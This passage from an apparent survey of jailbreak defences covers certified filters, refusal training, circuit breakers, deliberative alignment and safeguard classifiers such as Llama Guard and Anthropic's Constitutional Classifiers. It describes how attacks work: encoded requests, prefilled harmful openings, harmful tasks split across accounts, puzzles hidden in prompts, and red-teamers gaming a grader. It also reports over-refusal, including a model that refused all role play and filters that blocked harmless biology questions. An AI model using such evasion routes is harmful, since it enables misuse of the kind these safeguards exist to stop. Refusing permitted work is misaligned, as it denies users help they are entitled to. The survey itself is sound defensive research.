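In the scattered case, the filter has to check every way of erasing up to 20 of the 40 tokens. With the faster filter, Kumar and colleagues stopped at six erased tokens, which already took 28 seconds per prompt.

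Each check adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 611 would block about 46%. Real errors are not independent, and the DistilBERT filter did much better because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts. It passed 98% of safe prompts even when it checked for blocks of up to 30 tokens. At that rate, it would still refuse about 20,000 of every million harmless requests. The safe prompts in the test came from ChatGPT, not real users.

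The guarantee covers only added tokens. A user who rewords the request, translates it or presents it as fiction hasn't added anything that erasing could remove. The guarantee also doesn't help with the 8% of plain harmful prompts that the Llama 2 filter missed. Kumar and colleagues leave out attacks that make a safe prompt look harmful, since users have no reason to get their own requests refused. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, but an outsider who can plant text on a web page might want a user's requests to be refused.

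Checking only some of the erased versions takes less computation. When the method checked 30% of them, it still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but the guarantee no longer held.

### Policies about meaning

All these certificates protect a classifier's label. Other researchers have asked whether any filter could enforce a rule about what a text means or does. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two reasons to think none could.

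One argument about programs uses Rice's theorem, from 1953, which states that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter that blocked every harmful program and no others would be such an algorithm. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

Their other argument works for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the result, and that the filter doesn't know the code. It also counts a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden. For any harmless-looking output, some code turns a forbidden text into that output. The filter can't rule this out, so it must block everything or allow everything.

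This conclusion depends on a very strict standard, under which a filter fails if it passes an output that could conceivably be a coded message. It doesn't show how often users could use such codes to get around a filter, and it doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the user's instructions. Models also make mistakes when they follow complicated codes, though Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that can run programs makes fewer.

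Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, state the general rule. If a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. With a perfect filter, we could decide this for any text by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then running the filter on the prompt and text. So if no algorithm can decide the policy, a perfect filter for it cannot exist.

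Unlike a ban on a list of phrases, a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action fails this test. Any filter that blocks every such program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues describe several limits to their result. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though the theorem gives no way to build it. A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still make them extremely rarely in ordinary use. Software that monitors a running program can also perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as deleting a file, without predicting what the program will do, if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. They advise writing policies that set a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker, instead of demanding that a system never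 produce something.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Even a filter that judged every single output correctly could miss a prohibited task split across several conversations. The library chatbot won't write a book report, but a pupil could ask for a plot summary in one conversation, a list of themes in another and advice on opening paragraphs in a third. Each answer is acceptable, and together they make most of a report. Glukhov and colleagues show that a user can get help with seriously harmful tasks in the same way, because a filter that judges each text separately cannot account for how the user will combine them.

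This requires a user who knows how to divide the task and reassemble the answers, and someone with that knowledge may not need much help. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the risk varies from case to case, and recommend treating it as a security problem by monitoring users and limiting what each one can access. Monitoring works only if the service can tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies attackers who spread the parts of a task across accounts that the service can't connect.

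### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals. They regard this as the realistic case, because a filter as capable as the model could replace it.

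Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take everyone else a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers. The classic version starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Take n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 10. An outsider has to square ten times to get the answer, 16. The creator knows the primes, so they can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, find that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and get 2^4 = 16 directly. With enormous primes and a large t, the creator can make the outsider's task take as long as they like.

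Ball and colleagues hide a puzzle in a prompt by exploiting the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random. Someone who has the program that writes the prompts can work out from a finished text which random choices the program made. The attacker replaces those choices with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request, which both look random, so the prompt reads like an innocent one. The guarded model recovers both from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

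The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that existing assistants behave this way. Ball and colleagues built the model for the proof and agree that its behaviour is contrived, since an ordinary assistant doesn't search its prompts for puzzles. They rule out any fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model. The result matters most to someone who doesn't trust the people who made the model.

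A second theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. Its proof defines harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle that takes far longer still. The theorem is therefore relevant to harms that are hard to recognise, such as a business plan with a concealed bad effect, but not to those a filter can easily check for, such as the leak of a known password.

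Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't be achieved with filters outside the model. Their theorems support this if "achieved" means guaranteed for any model, but don't show how often a filter on a particular assistant would fail. They defend contrived examples by citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network, which exploited a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

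*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that software for rewriting prompts before the model reads them can't do three things together: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. For example, if prompts lie along a line with risk scores from 0 to 1, and only those below 0.5 are safe, the software must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is unsafe.

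A program has checked this proof line by line, so it doesn't contain an error like the one in Cheng and colleagues' theorem. But the check doesn't show that the assumptions fit real defences. The basic result covers only prompts exactly on the threshold, and showing that clearly unsafe prompts get past the filter requires further assumptions about how steeply risk rises. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude filters that block prompts outright, filters on outputs, and changes to the model's training. A filter that blocks at a threshold treats two nearly identical prompts in opposite ways, so it lacks the first property and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

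### Choosing the set of changes

A certificate can replace adaptive-attack tests only for the attacks it explicitly covers. Even for those, testing helps check that the proof and the code are correct and measure how conservative the bounds are. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), for example, offers a theoretical guarantee but also reports tests against adaptive attacks.

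Someone also has to choose the set of changes a proof covers, and attack research has often guided the choice. Jia and colleagues based their permitted word swaps on those in a published attack, and Kumar and colleagues began with text added to the end of a prompt because existing attacks used it. Bouri and colleagues object that many certified defences assume the defender has the attacker's synonym list, which is often unrealistic.

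Kumar and colleagues certified their filter against small attacks that scatter tokens through a prompt, even though they knew of no such attack. A defence can therefore come before the attack it protects against, but nobody yet knows whether real attackers will ever use this method.

Choosing which inputs a proof should cover is hardest for assistants. A jailbreak needn't resemble any original text, so the proof would have to cover every wording of a forbidden request, and nobody has defined that set precisely enough to prove anything about it.

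## Training assistants to refuse, 2022 to 2026

Developers use examples to teach assistants to refuse, and rely on them to generalise, because nobody can list every wording of a forbidden request. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, has little tendency to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 330 harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the version trained as an assistant gave almost none. Refusal training therefore works well when people ask plainly, and the defences below try to extend it to other cases.

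### From human ratings to written rules

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write good answers, including refusals, and the base model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Further training adjusts the assistant to score well with the reward model. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, this stage maximised

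E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the assistant's answer, r is the reward model's score, and β and γ are weights. KL measures how far the assistant's word probabilities π have moved from those of the starting model, π₀. The last term rewards the assistant for still predicting ordinary text z well. Only the first term can teach refusal, and it also rewards helpful answers.

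Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human ratings with ratings from a model that applies a list of written principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that in both methods the written rules only help to produce the ratings, so the assistant never sees the rules and has to infer them from examples.

### Two reasons refusal training fails

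Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. One is that an assistant's training objectives compete. The assistant has learned to follow instructions and continue text naturally as well as to refuse, so a user can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction. The other is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model learns many languages, formats and codes from its training text, but developers write refusal examples for only some of them.

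Wei and colleagues used these explanations to design jailbreaks and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. They used 32 harmful requests that were taken from the developers' own red-teaming or resembled those that were. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best jailbreak for each model succeeded on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and for every request at least one of the 28 jailbreaks worked.

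Control experiments supported both explanations. One jailbreak that relied on competing objectives succeeded on 25% of requests with GPT-4, and on none when the researchers reversed its instructions. Requests in a certain encoding mostly confused the older GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was capable enough to understand them and answered 34%, which made it the easier model to misuse in this case.

Claude v1.3 refused every request that involved role play, even a harmless one, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other kinds of jailbreak still worked on it. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve either problem and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They could only test the models from outside, so their evidence about the causes is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for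 the second explanation, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

In 2023, researchers proposed many defences against the programs that attack assistants by appending nonsensical strings to requests. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried the simplest defences first.

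One defence flags improbable text, which includes most of those strings. A language model gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it, and the filter blocks a prompt of n tokens if

−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) > T

The left side is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. Suppose each ordinary token has a probability of 10%, which adds 2.3 to the sum, and each gibberish token has a probability of 0.01%, which adds 9.2. A prompt with 200 ordinary tokens and 20 gibberish tokens averages 2.9, so the filter could miss it. Jain and colleagues therefore also checked the text in windows of ten tokens, because a window of gibberish would average 9.2.

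The whole-prompt and windowed filters both caught nearly every attack, but they also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts, which is far too many to refuse outright. When the attack program was also set to favour probable text, it almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% of its attacks got past the windowed one. Making the text more probable also made the attacks less effective. A jailbreak that a person writes in fluent sentences contains no improbable text for either filter to flag.

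Another defence uses a second model to paraphrase each prompt, which usually removes the added string. The table shows how often three small models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, then paraphrased | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing returned the models to roughly their normal behaviour, which for Alpaca meant complying with almost everything. It also made answers to ordinary prompts 10% to 15% worse on a standard comparison. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can find a prompt whose paraphrase contains the attack.

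A milder defence splits words into smaller tokens than usual, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because its refusal training had not covered such unusual tokens. That fits the second explanation of Wei and colleagues.

### Adversarial training on found attacks

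Adversarial training had been the most durable defence for images, but generating each attack on a language model took far more computation, so Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts written by people instead. This reduced the automated attack's success rate only from 96% to 95%. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it began repeating words such as "cannot" in reply to almost anything.

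*HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, includes a method called R2D2 that does train on generated attacks. Finding one attack from scratch took about 20 minutes, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 and improves a few of them at each training step. It then adjusts the model to minimise

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(s | x) + L_chat

where x is the attacked prompt, t is the compliant opening that the attack tries to produce, and s is a refusal. The first term makes t less likely and the second makes s more likely. L_chat is the error on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model from forgetting how to hold one.

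The attack that R2D2 was trained against succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against Llama 2's assistants. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently, just as earlier training on misspellings or synonyms had given limited protection against other attacks. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 for general conversation, while a comparable model scored 6.5. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger gap, with the comparable model scoring 7.6.

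### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Qi and colleagues found that safe and unsafe models differed mostly in the first few tokens of their answers, a weakness that several kinds of jailbreak exploit. An assistant writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it. When the researchers tested Llama 2 on harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%.

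The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x can be split into two parts:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer. Suppose training cuts the first factor from 80% to 0.1% and leaves the second at 90%. The chance of the harmful answer falls from 72% to 0.09%, which looks excellent in a test. But if anything makes the answer begin with h₁, the chance of the harmful answer is 90%. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 continued it more than half the time.

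Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper than an opening refusal. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to help with something harmful and then stops. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it stops producing harmful openings that the reward model could penalise.

Qi and colleagues wrote such examples artificially. Each has a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Training minimises

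α · E[−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where x′ and y′ are harmless requests and the model's original answers to them. They set k to zero half the time and otherwise chose it at random between 1 and 100. With 256 harmful examples, the model's rate of continuing a harmful answer from its first five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. An automated attack still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. General answer quality fell slightly, with the model preferred to a reference model in 49.5% of comparisons instead of 51.8%. That comparison doesn't show how many harmless requests the model refused.

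Later methods continue this approach. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through an answer. The model's internal signals at those tokens show whether the text is harmful much more clearly than the answer's own words do. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and trains the model to write an assessment and a decision before its answer.

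Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, may have another shortcut. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), ordinary safety training made one such model respond safely to 99% or more of attacks. When the researchers forced the attacks through the sub-networks that the original model would have used, the rate fell to 54–61%. Training had mostly sent the attacks to other sub-networks and left the unsafe ones unchanged. With a method that repaired the unsafe sub-networks, the rate stayed at 94% or above in the same test.

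### Intervening inside the model

Circuit breakers, the method of Zou and colleagues, act on what happens inside a model while it writes a harmful answer, however the user obtained it. At each layer, a model represents text as a long list of numbers. Training compares the original model's numbers, h_old, with the new model's, h_new, and minimises

c₁ · max(0, cos(h_old(a), h_new(a))) + c₂ · ‖h_old(b) − h_new(b)‖

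Here a is harmful text and b is text the model should handle as before. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The first term pushes the new model's numbers for harmful text away from the ones that used to produce the answer, and the second keeps its numbers for other text in place. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, the answer usually breaks off or turns into nonsense.

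The table shows attack success rates for three models based on Mistral 7B.

| Test | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Automated search that R2D2 trained against | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Requests rewritten by another language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Harmful answer already begun | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
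| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did better against the attack it was trained on, but circuit breakers did better in most of the other tests. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful outputs instead of attacks, so their results are evidence that a defence can work against attacks its designers didn't train on. But they used a fixed set of attacks to choose the training settings, and protection was weaker for kinds of harm that differed from the training examples.

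Scores for knowledge and conversation fell by about 1% or less, but they don't measure unnecessary refusals. On harmless conversations from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single exchanges. Nasr and colleagues later got past circuit breakers with adaptive attacks.

Latent adversarial training also works on the internal numbers, but it attacks them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part f and a second part g, and add a change δ of limited size between them. Training alternates between two steps:

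choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

adjust the model to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

L measures how far the model is from giving the stated answer. FreeLB similarly changed a classifier's word vectors, whereas this method changes several deeper layers at once. It doesn't require finding a prompt that would cause the change, so training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2.

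The method, combined with refusal training and changes to the word vectors, cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama 3 from 19.7% to 0.9%. For attacks that began the model's answer for it, the rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that were worded like harmful ones, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested prompts by hand and found some that still worked.

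### Reasoning over the policy

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the written rules and has it reason about how they apply before it answers. OpenAI developed the method for o1 and its successors, which write out their reasoning.

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. They show it prompts together with the relevant safety policy and collect its reasoning and answers. A reward model that can read the policy filters out the poor ones.
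3. They remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it, so that it learns what the policy says.
4. They use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, to improve how it reasons.

In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request with a simple letter code. The model decodes it, recognises the attempt to get around the policy, and refuses. Wei and colleagues had predicted that safety training would fail on such requests, because earlier models could read these codes but had not learned to refuse requests written in them. A model that decodes the text in its reasoning can apply the rules to the decoded request.

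OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless requests. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found a trade-off instead. The preview version of o1 responded safely to 17 of 20 adversarial prompts, compared with 13 for GPT-4o, but refused two of 20 harmless ones, while GPT-4o refused none. These samples are too small to settle the question. *STAR-S* (2026) compares several safety training methods on one open reasoning model. The model wrongly refused 12.9% of harmless test requests before this training and between 7.3% and 32.9% afterwards, depending on the method.

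Deliberative alignment has given weaker results when developers copy it to other models. In *STAIR* (2025), it raised one open model's safety score on plain harmful requests from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is best. On requests that another language model had rewritten, the score rose only from 0.34 to 0.38. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on the reasoning of larger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but kept some of their base models' unsafe behaviour. When one failed on a request, it often answered the same request safely in at least five of eight tries.

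When the trained model gave unsafe answers, its internal numbers were also closer to the base model's. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers and kept the one whose internal numbers differed most from the base model's. Attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%, and the model had to generate eight answers for each request.

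### Does more reasoning help?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them on any attacks or needing to know which attack was coming. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased, though there were important exceptions.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only if attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely cause is that a model can write something harmful in its reasoning before it refuses, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so.

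*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, and that even light training on attacked inputs increases the benefit. Reasoning therefore supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) cautions that the greater intelligence that comes with reasoning can create new risks.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these experiments, and some, such as Claude Fable 5.1, also have separate classifiers guarding them. If a jailbreak fails against one of these guarded models, the model may have refused or a classifier may have blocked it. Measuring what training contributes therefore requires testing with the classifiers switched off.

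### When users can retrain the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to download. A user who has the weights can run the model without any external filter, write the opening words of its answers, or train it further, so they don't need a jailbreak.

Further training quickly undoes refusal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's assistant on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The updates most changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, where the safety training had had its effect. Harmless training can also weaken refusals by accident. After Llama 2 was trained to summarise conversations, it gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time, although the same training hardly changed Google's Gemma.

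Companies that let customers retrain a model on the company's own computers can limit this damage, because they control how the training works. Qi and colleagues multiply each token's usual training update by

w = 2σ(β · (log p_old − log p_new))

where p_old and p_new are the token's probabilities under the original and retrained models, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1. The constant β is 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after the fifth. If a token becomes ten times as likely as before, w falls to about 0.02 for those early tokens but only to 0.89 for the later ones. The model can therefore learn a new task without changing how its answers begin.

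With this limit, a model trained on the 100 harmful examples gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%. The summarising model's rate fell from 23.4% to 3.2%, and its summaries were almost as good. On mathematics problems, however, accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the limit. The developer can't recall the copies, so a weakness in a published model is as hard to patch as one in Glaze. Training with artificial recovery examples made Llama 2 somewhat more resistant to harmful retraining, but the retraining still worked. Jain and colleagues saw little point in defending open models against attackers who have the weights, because those attackers can remove the safety training or choose a model that never had any.

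The remaining option is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model before release, so that stripping out its refusals exposes less. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training to strengthen several methods for doing this. The resulting models needed substantially more examples to relearn the knowledge, but they could still relearn it.

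## Separate classifiers that watch the assistant, 2023 to 2026

A company that runs an assistant on its own computers can add a safeguard classifier, a second model that checks what users send and what the assistant writes and can block either. The classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so it avoids the conflict between helping and refusing that Wei and colleagues blamed for many jailbreaks.

Meta released an early classifier of this kind in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama Guard* why they didn't reuse content moderation tools such as Perspective. Those tools ran on small models, enforced a fixed policy, and gave customers no way to retrain them. They also treated a user's message and an assistant's reply as the same kind of text. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an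 unsafe reply, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo.

Meta made Llama Guard by further training the smallest Llama 2 model on prompts and responses labelled by its red team. The model's input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as a score. In some training examples, Meta removed the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the list it was given. An operator can therefore change the policy by editing the list, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard two years later.

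The table shows how well three tools separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. The score combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, from real conversations with AI | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

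The first row favours Llama Guard because the labels follow its own policy. Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's test rose to 0.872 when the input included a few examples for each category. All three tests are static. Inan and colleagues warn that prompt injection might alter Llama Guard's decisions, and that the model may work poorly in languages other than English.

### Written categories and synthetic examples

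Anthropic built its classifiers for the narrower purpose of stopping universal jailbreaks on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. That figure assumes the steps are independent, which they wouldn't be with a universal jailbreak, because it would work on nearly all of them.

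The training has four stages:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A model with no refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
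4. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results and on a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

The permitted categories are meant to limit false positives, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real abuse. Attack research still contributes the disguises used in the third stage.

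One classifier checks the user's prompt. It also learns to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because the classifier that checks outputs couldn't decode the answer without seeing the prompt.

### Stopping an answer midway

Users expect to see an answer appear as the assistant writes it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. It estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

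λ · L_text + Σ L(y, p_t), summed over every token t

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens, and L measures the error in that estimate. L_text is the error in predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues include with a weight λ to guard against overfitting.

At the start of training, p_t is the score at token t alone. By the later stages it is the highest score so far, which matches the service, where a blocked answer stays blocked. Suppose four successive tokens would score 0.02, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.10, and the service stops an answer when a score exceeds 0.5. The answer ends at the third token, so the low fourth score makes no difference.

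### Two versions, two sets of results

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants knew the system's general design and tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours, based on usage logs, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. A language model compared the answers they obtained with those of a model without safeguards.

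None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of the unguarded model. No participant answered more than six questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's, even across several reports. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

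The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version to block information about chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs.

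The thousands of hours of red teaming were therefore done on a different system from the one with the 0.38% figure. The practical version was tested only on a fixed set of attacks, although those attacks weren't in its training data and some were designed to get past classifiers.

### What the ASL-3 reports cover

In May 2025 Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4, its first model under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy requires these protections once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

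Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes protections with a limited scope. The classifiers at first dealt only with biological weapons, and the measures don't aim to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The main analysis assumes an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. It provisionally leaves out someone who could get a complete plan in one short session, although Anthropic thinks the classifiers would reduce that risk too.

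Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm, not complete protection. The classifiers are one of several obstacles. Anthropic also uses slower, more powerful classifiers to detect jailbreaks afterwards, offers outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting one, and has contractors monitor public forums and black markets. It exempts some customers from the classifiers after checking who they are and why they need access.

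The evidence includes a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, four succeeded on all eight. Those four each took an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Even after they had a technique that worked on seven questions, the eighth took at least three more hours. Participants received feedback from the grader, which a real attacker would not have, but the version they attacked was larger than the one Anthropic released and was allowed to block more harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the released classifiers might be easier to beat.

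In automated tests, the release version blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. Anthropic expected new techniques to appear. Based on how quickly it thought it could find and fix weaknesses, it forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

Fixing a weakness can also increase false positives. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%.

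### When two filters make the same mistakes

Anthropic describes its safeguards as defence in depth, an arrangement in which an attacker must get past several imperfect layers. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and 1,000 attacks arrive. The first filter lets 100 through. If the filters' errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those, and 1% of all attacks succeed. If both filters miss the same attacks, all 100 succeed. If the second misses half of the 100, 5% of all attacks succeed.

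Overlap has the opposite effect on false positives. If each filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and either can block, together they block almost 1% when their errors are independent but only 0.5% when they flag the same requests. The best pair of filters would miss different attacks and wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues tested the layers of their system on a sample of prompts from the red-teaming exercise. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the assistant with only its safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the first two layers. The sample can't show whether the output classifier's errors were independent of those of the first two layers, because that would require its miss rate on all the attacks.

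Showing that the layers fail independently on a sample of old attacks also gives little assurance against an adaptive attacker, who will look for inputs that get past every layer. Attackers found such inputs for the 2025 classifiers.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of attack that beat the older design. In one, the user splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately and scatters them through a longer text. In the other, the assistant disguises its answer so that nobody can understand it without the prompt. Both attacks worked because one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer, but neither checked the two together.

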